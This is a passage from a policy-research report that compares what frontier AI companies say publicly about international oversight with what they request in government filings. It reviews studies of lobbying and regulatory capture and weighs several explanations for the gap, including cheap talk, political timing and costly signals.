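- Safety advocates worry about catastrophic and long-term risks.
- Public interest AI covers civil liberties, equity and creators' rights.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset.

The researchers compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo before choosing Gemini, which was cheaper. The two models agreed on about 99% of commenter types and 85% of worldviews. This suggests the classifications are fairly consistent, but both models could misread a comment in the same way. The researchers corrected a few errors by hand but did not report checking the results against a sample coded by people.

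The "civil society" group contains 9,318 of the 9,583 remaining comments. Under the instructions, it includes every trade association, along with private individuals, governments and non-technology companies, so the US Chamber of Commerce is counted with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. There are probably too few trade associations to change the profile of such a large group, but the industry totals leave out organisations that do much of the industry's lobbying.

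The close reading by Carvão and colleagues is more useful for comparing companies. They found broad agreement in the private sector that the United States should lead in AI and that federal law should override state law. They describe OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, while Microsoft, IBM and Intel put more emphasis on trust and voluntary risk management. Venture capital investors opposed regulation most strongly. One of them, True Ventures, called state requirements to assess the impact of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Anthropic was the main exception, since it advocated for safety and also took a hawkish position on national security.

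These labels are loose. Google appears among the responsible AI advocates because it supported publishing documentation about models, and elsewhere among the accelerationists because it wanted preemption. A company can want both, but then its label depends on which passage one reads. The researchers also write that Anthropic argued for "binding regulation", although the sentence they quote from its filing calls for mandatory testing only if there is evidence of critical risks. Carvão is a former IBM executive who invests in technology companies, and the paper sorts both IBM and start-up investors into camps.

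#### What the paper found on international cooperation

None of the six worldviews concerns international oversight. The model was also instructed to label a comment as hawkish if it stressed American leadership in the context of international competition. A company that proposed joint safety tests with allies to stay ahead of China could therefore receive the same label as one that wanted only tighter chip controls.

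The researchers noted some international requests in the 45 filings they read closely. Intel wanted rules informed by the standards of ISO and its sister body for electrical technology. BSA, the software association, wanted rules to align with those of international standards bodies, and the bank JPMorgan Chase wanted countries to harmonise their rules. These three requests reach step two on the oversight scale at most. Snowflake, a data company, proposed an international arrangement for sharing data, which would involve no oversight. The paper also mentions Anthropic's proposed agreements against chip smuggling and calls them treaties.

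The researchers also write in their summary that Microsoft supported alignment with international frameworks. But the passage they quote for this comes from Intel, so the summary is weak evidence of Microsoft's position.

The paper does not mention Google's "test once, run everywhere" proposal. It also reports no request for an IAEA-style body, but it was not looking for one and could have missed such a request, as it missed Google's.

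Shorter surveys of the same comments have a similar gap. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists the main themes as infrastructure, preemption, export controls, adoption, national security and copyright. *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, does mention Google's objection to foreign "regulatory checkpoints". That objection shows what Google wanted other governments to stop doing, which is only part of a position on international oversight.

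Carvão has since worked on a tool for scoring AI policy proposals, described in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026). It rates each proposal on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. None of these criteria measures whether a proposal is international, so a treaty on AI inspection and a purely American law could both score highly on the first two.

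### Two records kept by critics of the companies

AI Lab Watch is a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who wants AI companies to do more to prevent catastrophes. Its record of company advocacy collects public letters, positions on bills and news reports. In a summary from the autumn of 2025, he concluded that all the American frontier companies opposed strong regulation to varying degrees, and that all except Anthropic supported preempting state laws even without an adequate federal law to replace them.

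The record is useful mainly because it links to original documents that readers can check. It has no sampling rule, and one person made the judgements. His standard for strong regulation is also high. His impression was that two frontier safety bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were too weak to make much difference, although he deferred to experts who thought they would do substantial good. A company could support both bills and still appear in his summary as an opponent of strong regulation.

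The Future of Life Institute's lobbying indicator, published in July 2025, covers seven companies and three subjects: the EU's AI Act, state bills in the US, and preemption. It describes each company's conduct in words, with links to sources, and gives no scores. The institute found no public information on any of these subjects for the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The only entry for xAI is Elon Musk's endorsement of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. In practice, the indicator compares Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Several links carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, so the compilers probably used the chatbot to find sources, which is a reason to check the links even though the entries may be correct.

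The two records differ on a letter that Anthropic sent to California's governor about SB 1047. The company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. The institute describes this as cautious support, while Stein-Perlman describes Anthropic as neutral and thinks many people have read too much support into the letter. His reading seems slightly better to me, because a company that wanted the governor to sign could have asked him to, but neither is unreasonable. Since two critics of the industry classified one short letter differently, researchers would have at least as much trouble classifying a speaker's claim that the world "may need something like an IAEA".

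The institute and Stein-Perlman also treat trade associations differently. The institute says Meta opposed the RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups", including CCIA. Stein-Perlman attributes the opposition to the groups and names some of their members. His practice is safer because a member may not share its association's position.

Neither the indicator nor the AI Lab Watch summary covers proposals for an international AI body. The AI Act is the only supranational law in either.

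### Interviews and studies of regulatory capture

Another group of studies examines regulatory capture and how companies influence policy, regardless of what they say in public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes lobbying that fails and lobbying that leads to a good rule.

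One study used interviews with AI policy experts because most information about industry influence is not public. The 17 anonymous interviews took place in January and February 2024, mostly with people at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and with one current and one former congressional staffer. Each interviewee was shown a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

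| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The list may have prompted some of these answers. The counts also measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews contain outsiders' accounts of what companies do.

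Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas much public debate concerned the opposite danger, that large companies would seek strict rules to keep out new competitors. This finding is relevant to the suspicion that Altman and Amodei want international oversight to protect their market position. But the interviews took place before the Trump administration returned and before most of the speeches and filings compared here, so they are mainly of historical interest.

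In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters articles from periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common accompanying argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

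The choice of articles strongly affected what Birhane and colleagues found. They identified lobbying in 40% of the articles from the forum and 3% of those from Reuters. Two people coded each article separately. At first they listed exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then settled their differences by discussion, which can correct oversights but doesn't make the categories clearer to an outsider. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. That caution fits poorly with their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Several of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab, which opposed the EU's plans to simplify its digital laws.

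A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tests whether companies use written comments to overwhelm officials with technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI. After removing short comments, duplicates and supplementary files, they used language models to help identify and classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

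Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did. The researchers therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through better information.

Industry associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of companies, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies making general claims and associations arguing in the terms that agencies use. If so, a company's own filing may be a poor guide to the detailed legal case that industry makes on its behalf.

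The study measures citations, not what commenters wanted. A group could cite 50 sources that all support one side, so the data don't fully support the researchers' description of civil society groups as "honest brokers". The researchers also cite Alexander Love's work on 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. The fact that an agency cited a company's comment is therefore weak evidence that the comment had any effect.

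Topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, could avoid some problems of fixed categories. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used text analysis to map views on AI in submissions to the US government. But such methods are best at finding common themes, so a handful of comments proposing an international inspectorate would probably not form their own topic.

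### Whether companies oppose regulation more in private

Critics of AI companies often say that the companies oppose regulation more strongly in private than in public. Stein-Perlman gave this as his impression in his 2025 summary, which otherwise relied on public information. In an online discussion of Anthropic's advocacy, one commenter reported hearing from a few people in Washington and the EU that Anthropic and other companies were more firmly against regulation than their public statements suggested. The commenter had asked these people to say on the record what Anthropic had said at a particular meeting, and they declined. Another participant had heard similar accounts.

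These accounts are testimony, most of it second-hand. The sources may have good reasons to stay anonymous, since a policy adviser who describes a private meeting may not be invited to another. But without a name, a date or a quotation, nobody can check whether a company opposed regulation in general or objected to one clause of one bill. People who dislike a company's lobbying are also more likely to take their stories to its critics. The accounts are a reason to look for documents, but they should be given little weight until supporting documents are found.

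Journalists have reported private lobbying for both less and more government oversight. OpenAI's 2022 white paper to EU officials asked for lighter duties, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly lobbied for the US government to review more companies' models. The white paper became public through freedom of information requests. Such requests are less useful in Washington because the US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress.

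Research on voluntary promises comes closer to comparing what companies say with what they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies' public disclosures against their promises to the US government. IBM, for example, lost a point because the researchers found no lasting arrangement for sharing information about its Granite models with the government. This method could miss a confidential arrangement, and it does not test whether companies lobby against policies they praise.

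### The comparison that is missing

| Study | Material | What the researchers recorded | Closest link to international oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvão and colleagues | 10,068 comments, 45 read closely | Worldviews on AI | A few requests about standards |
| AI Lab Watch | Public letters, positions and news reports | Support for or opposition to laws | The EU AI Act |
| Future of Life Institute | Public information on seven companies | Lobbying on three subjects | The EU AI Act |
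| Wei and colleagues | 17 interviews | Channels of influence | Examples from the AI Act |
| Birhane and colleagues | 100 news articles | Mechanisms of capture | Coverage of AI summits |
| Tran and colleagues | 2,664 comments | Sources cited | None |

Researchers have measured companies' positions on domestic regulation, using rough but usable categories, but have hardly measured their positions on international oversight. Without such measurements, some writers assume that companies will treat the two alike. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, predicts that companies will lobby against restraint much as they lobby against current regulation. That is a reasonable guess, but a company can take different positions on domestic regulation and international oversight. OpenAI, for instance, resisted parts of California's SB 53 by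 offering to comply with a European code instead.

Much of the missing work would be fairly easy. The comments on the AI Action Plan are public, and Carvão and colleagues have published their classifications. A researcher could search the comments for any proposed international body, record the body's powers and members, and have a second person code the same passages. Collecting each company's speeches from the same months and coding them by the same rules would be harder.

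## Competing explanations of the difference

There are five plausible explanations for the difference between what frontier AI companies say about international oversight and what they ask for in their government filings. More than one may be true, and the mix may differ by company.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose someone selling a used car tells a buyer that the engine is sound. A seller with a bad engine would say the same, so the buyer learns nothing. If the seller adds a one-year warranty, the buyer learns something, because a warranty would be expensive for a seller who knew the engine was failing. The claim about the engine is cheap talk, and the warranty is a costly signal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would cause the sender to lose political standing, reputation or money if they didn't follow through.

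Economic research summarised in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found that cheap talk, meaning messages with no direct penalty for lying, can still be informative when the interests of speaker and listener are sufficiently aligned. Two friends arranging to meet, for example, have no reason to lie about the place.

No government is close to creating an IAEA-style body, so a chief executive who would fight its inspectors can endorse the idea as easily as one who would welcome them. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of the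 same column. Hardly anyone in the industry would object to that principle, and the column does not mention anyone who would enforce it.

Critics add that talk of distant dangers can delay nearer-term rules. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer unwelcome findings by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead respond to the threat of regulation by flooding the debate with potential future risks.

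A blogger who writes as jeanne-s makes a related case against OpenAI. The company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 on the grounds that the federal government should regulate AI, but then, according to the blogger, did not use its political access to seek federal rules. The blogger argues that this lets OpenAI keep supporting regulation in general, because "every concrete proposal is the wrong one".

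That goes too far, since OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 and called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. There is also no direct evidence that companies use a global body as a delaying tactic. No company tells a legislature to wait for an international agency in any of the documents compared here. OpenAI asked California to defer to the federal government or to a European code that already existed.

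If a company asked a government for international inspection that would restrict the company's own models, that would be strong evidence against the cheap-talk explanation. None of the filings contains such a request.

People also often accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which is a different charge. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made it against Amodei's latest proposals, arguing that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that smaller developers can't.

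Unlike a company that praises rules it doesn't want, a company seeking regulatory capture would presumably ask for those rules wherever officials are drafting policy. The filings therefore count against capture as the motive for endorsing a global body. They don't rule it out as a motive for supporting domestic testing rules, which Anthropic did request in writing.

The companies can also be both sincere and self-interested. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says many of their safety views are "very genuinely held". He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals, many of which are Chinese and release models that customers can run themselves. Rules on the most capable models could help with both the safety concerns and the commercial threat.

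### The question that officials asked

The March 2025 filings may reflect only what the companies were asked. US officials requested priorities for sustaining American dominance, and a policy team that sincerely wanted an international inspectorate could still have left it out as irrelevant to that request. This explanation is an inference from the wording of the request, and none of the critics cited here considers it.

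The same explanation applies to later documents, such as the White House accord of September 2026. That accord was about what American companies would do inside their own organisations, so the lack of a role for other countries is weak evidence of what the signatories wanted abroad.

This explanation has limits, because the companies did raise international matters when they cared enough. Anthropic proposed binding agreements with other governments against chip smuggling, and OpenAI brought up foreign regulation in an October 2025 consultation about American rules. Their silence on a global body therefore suggests low priority, though not opposition.

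When the UN asked directly about international cooperation, CCIA opposed binding outcomes. If OpenAI or Google had said the same in its own name, the wording of the American request would no longer explain much of the difference. The companies' comments to HLAB-AI in 2024, if they sent any, could settle this.

### Political timing

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation" and dropped the subject as political power shifted towards deregulation. The sequence of events fits this account fairly well. The new administration revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the companies did not ask for a global body in March, and in May Altman told senators that European-style approval would be disastrous.

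Events at the end of 2026 also fit this explanation. Common Dreams cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that technology firms which had given heavily to Trump were hurrying to donate to Democrats before the midterm elections. Democrats won by a wide margin, which made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The November calls for limits came a few weeks after the elections.

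Amodei gave a similar account in his June essay. He wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip controls because these "felt like all that was possible". But he attributed this more to a lack of evidence than to a change of government. He thought most policymakers couldn't see why AI needed special treatment until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous a model could be to cybersecurity.

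The dates weaken this explanation more than its supporters acknowledge. AI Now's own example is Altman, who called regulation "essential" in testimony in May 2023 and was lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months. That puts his reversal at about August 2024 at the latest, five months before Trump took office. Altman also switched from backing an inspectorate to backing a US-led coalition under Biden, whose government was still sponsoring UN work on AI.

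A friendlier US government does not explain the subject's return either. Altman revived the IAEA comparison in New Delhi at a summit where Kratsios rejected global governance. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council the day after Trump told the General Assembly he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as The Korea Times reported. A week earlier, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described the president and Congress as in no hurry to act.

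A narrower version of the explanation is still possible. Executives may say what they like in speeches, while policy staff avoid asking an official in writing for something the official has publicly rejected. Lehane told Axios that OpenAI was promoting its economic proposals in the states because they had a better chance of success there. If this version is right, companies should ask for a global body in their filings to governments that want one, such as France.

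### A coalition led by the United States

The difference is smaller if executives calling for global governance never had a UN inspectorate in mind. In June Amodei described his coalition of democracies as a "coordinated internationalization" of the rules he wanted in the United States, backed by chip controls. On this view, companies that ask Washington for testing and export controls are already asking for the first parts of an international order.

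Amodei makes the connection more explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes his plan for China as coordination on safety combined with continued export controls. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he thinks tighter controls would help the United States keep its lead and so give American companies room to develop models more carefully. The chip controls and federal tests in Anthropic's 2025 filing fit this strategy closely.

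Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks the strategy contradicts itself. He asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. These objections to the policy are serious, but even if they are right, Amodei has mostly been consistent in supporting it.

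OpenAI's record fits this explanation less well. Altman told the Security Council that a company or country which believes only it can be trusted with AI "can use that belief to justify almost anything else", according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*. The warning is awkward because he had proposed a forum led by one country less than three months earlier.

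OpenAI has also been flexible about which countries count as democratic partners. In an 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin recalled that OpenAI had announced its part in a data-centre deal in the United Arab Emirates, a hereditary monarchy, as "a huge win for democracy". Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in 2023, replied that it "certainly looks cynical to me".

The three chief executives don't all want the same coalition either. According to TechRound, Hassabis said at the G7 lunch that he wanted an international technical body, supported by the leading laboratories, that would update its standards every quarter, while Altman stressed broad access. Several of the rules that OpenAI and Google complained about in March 2025 came from the EU and Britain, which any coalition of democracies would include. Those complaints are consistent with support for a coalition only if the United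 States writes most of its rules.

OpenAI has also distinguished its positions by time rather than geography. In an essay on AI progress, it argued that most uses of AI at around today's capability should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and treated superintelligence as a separate case. On this reading, the filings are about present products and the speeches are about future systems. This distinction was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as OpenAI predicts that those systems will arrive sooner, because an agency with inspectors would take years to set up.

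### Different people within a company

Companies' public statements and government filings can differ without anyone lying, because the people behind them have different purposes. A chief executive speaks with the company's reputation in mind and sometimes from conviction. Policy staff need something useful from a particular agency, and a trade association needs wording that all its members can accept. Tran and colleagues suggested that companies and associations divide the work of persuading regulators, but did not apply the idea to international oversight.

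This explanation fits Google best, because Hassabis runs one laboratory in a much larger company that also sells cloud computing. Meta's chief scientist signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter nine months after the company asked the EU to delete its rules for general-purpose models. At OpenAI, Brockman has funded a group that fights AI regulation, though he also signed the 2023 proposal for an inspectorate and the November 2026 memo on limits.

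Brockman's case also counts against this explanation, since differences between departments can't explain contradictory messages from one person. Lehane's case is stronger evidence. In August 2025 he asked California to accept the European Code, and that October he asked the White House to guard against burdensome international regulations. The following May he told reporters that OpenAI would support a global body that included China. Jeanne-s makes the less charitable claim that OpenAI's leaders deliberately tell each audience what it wants to hear.

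A chief executive can also overrule the policy team, so if a difference lasts for years, the chief executive at least tolerates it. A difference that lasts only a few weeks may be an oversight.

### Matched pairs

Each row below pairs statements the same company made to different audiences, as close together as the record allows. "None" means the company proposed no international arrangement for overseeing developers.

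| Company | Statement | Step | Paired statement or document | Step | Time apart | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Essay on superintelligence, 22 May 2023 | 4 | Altman's remarks on the draft AI Act, 24 May 2023 | None | 2 days | Cheap talk, weakly |
| Google | Hassabis on an IAEA-like monitor, February 2025 | 4 | AI Action Plan filing, 13 March 2025 | 2 | About a month | Different people |
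| Anthropic | Amodei on the Paris summit, February 2025 | 1 | AI Action Plan filing, 6 March 2025 | None | Under a month | Question asked |
| OpenAI | Altman's Senate testimony, 8 May 2025 | None | AI Action Plan filing, 13 March 2025 | 2 | 8 weeks | Political timing |
| OpenAI | Altman in New Delhi, 19 February 2026 | 1 or 4 | Letter to the White House, 27 October 2025 | 2 | Under 4 months | Cheap talk or question asked |
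| OpenAI | Altman at the Security Council, 23 September 2026 | 1 | White House accord, 29 September 2026 | None | 6 days | Question asked |
| Anthropic | Amodei at the Security Council, 23 September 2026 | 2 | Amodei's outline for Congress, 30 November 2026 | 1 | About 10 weeks | US-led coalition |
| Meta | Remarks at the UN, September 2025 | None | Request to the European Commission, October 2025 | None | A few weeks | No gap to explain |

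Only the first two pairs clearly begin at step four. Google's pair is clearer evidence for cheap talk than OpenAI's, which is only weak evidence because Altman was objecting to one draft law.

In the New Delhi pair, whether OpenAI's letter asked for less than Altman's speech depends on how one reads the speech. If he meant an agency with the IAEA's powers, the letter asked for far less. If he meant only a place to coordinate, the letter ranks a step higher on the scale than the speech. Even so, the two have different aims, since OpenAI wanted to influence standards bodies in order to limit what they would require. The scale misses this difference because it doesn't measure whether a company wants to use a body's power or contain it.

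OpenAI's European blueprint of January 2026 is closer in date to the New Delhi speech than the White House letter, and it did not seek to change the EU's rules for frontier models. Those rules are on step four, so OpenAI was already subject to binding supranational inspection when Altman said the world might need it. Comparing the speech with the blueprint favours the explanation that the difference comes from the question asked.

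Anthropic's pairs show small differences. In the last pair, Amodei proposes much stronger measures at home than internationally. He wants American law to require assessments and audits and to let the government stop the training or release of a model, but he wants only coordination with China. Four days after Anthropic's 2025 filing, he spoke at a Council on Foreign Relations event that was also about American leadership, so he seems to have given both audiences much the same message that week.

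### Meta as the comparison case

Meta's leaders have not campaigned for an IAEA for AI, so Meta is a useful comparison for companies whose leaders have. Press accounts of Meta's March 2025 filing mention no international body, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for one in theirs. Since the request was missing whether or not the chief executive had endorsed the idea, its absence cannot distinguish sincere support from insincere support.

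The companies differed more where a rule already applied to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice, and Meta refused. Meta then asked the Commission to delete the duties for general-purpose models, which none of the other three is known to have done. If the speeches were entirely empty, the companies that gave them would probably treat European rules more as Meta did.

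The comparison has limits. Microsoft signed the full Code and xAI signed its safety chapter, although their leaders have said much less about international oversight, so a company can sign without supporting a global agency. Meta also had a commercial reason to be stricter than the others, because it was defending its open models.

### What the companies have paid

CSET divides costly signals into four kinds. The first is tied hands, where the sender makes a public commitment and loses face by breaking it. The others are sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start; instalment costs, which it pays over time; and reducible costs, which it can recover later. AI companies, Anthropic most of all, have offered examples of tied hands, sunk costs and instalment costs.

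Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, Yeni Şafak reported. This pledge constrains the company only weakly, because Anthropic decides how much is necessary.

Amodei's offer to admit embedded evaluators is stronger. He says Anthropic had begun working with some by November. People with employee-like access can notice when a company breaks its word, which outsiders have usually been unable to do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that, of the voluntary commitments companies made to the Biden White House, only the one on public reporting gave the public a way to check compliance. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) usefully suggests looking beyond explicit promises, which are hard to judge in such a technical field, to conduct such as allowing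 audits.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow, InfoCom reports. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times. The delay is probably a real sacrifice, though nobody outside the company can verify that training would otherwise have started in November. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day of the announcement, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

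Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build its successors, but Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of only 14 days. The difference is defensible because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that don't. It also makes the voluntary wait weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave under the full rule.

Asking for binding rules can be a sacrifice, but only if the rules would hurt the company that asks. Two of Amodei's requests meet this condition fairly well. He wants states to remain free to set stricter rules than the federal government, and companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm. OpenAI's March 2025 filing had asked for relief on both points. The testing requirements are more ambiguous, for the reason Sacks gives. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes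 that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

OpenAI's most recent offer is harder to assess. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and they want laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. These limits would bind OpenAI if anyone enforced them. But OpenAI earlier promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, and the team received between 1% and 2%, according to a *New Yorker* report that jeanne-s cites.

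*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, identifies two further weaknesses in promises about very powerful AI. Both seem to apply to companies as well. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the promise-breaker could gain from a decisive lead. The people who made the promise may also change their minds or be replaced. Anthropic, for instance, now has public shareholders, who may not share its founders' willingness to give up revenue.

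Nearly all of these signals are about domestic oversight or self-restraint. To show it was serious about international oversight, a company could give evaluators appointed by several governments the same access as its embedded evaluators. Anthropic's voluntary tests with the British safety institute are a small example. A company could also ask the State Department in a public filing to negotiate inspection of the company's laboratories, but no frontier company has published such a filing.
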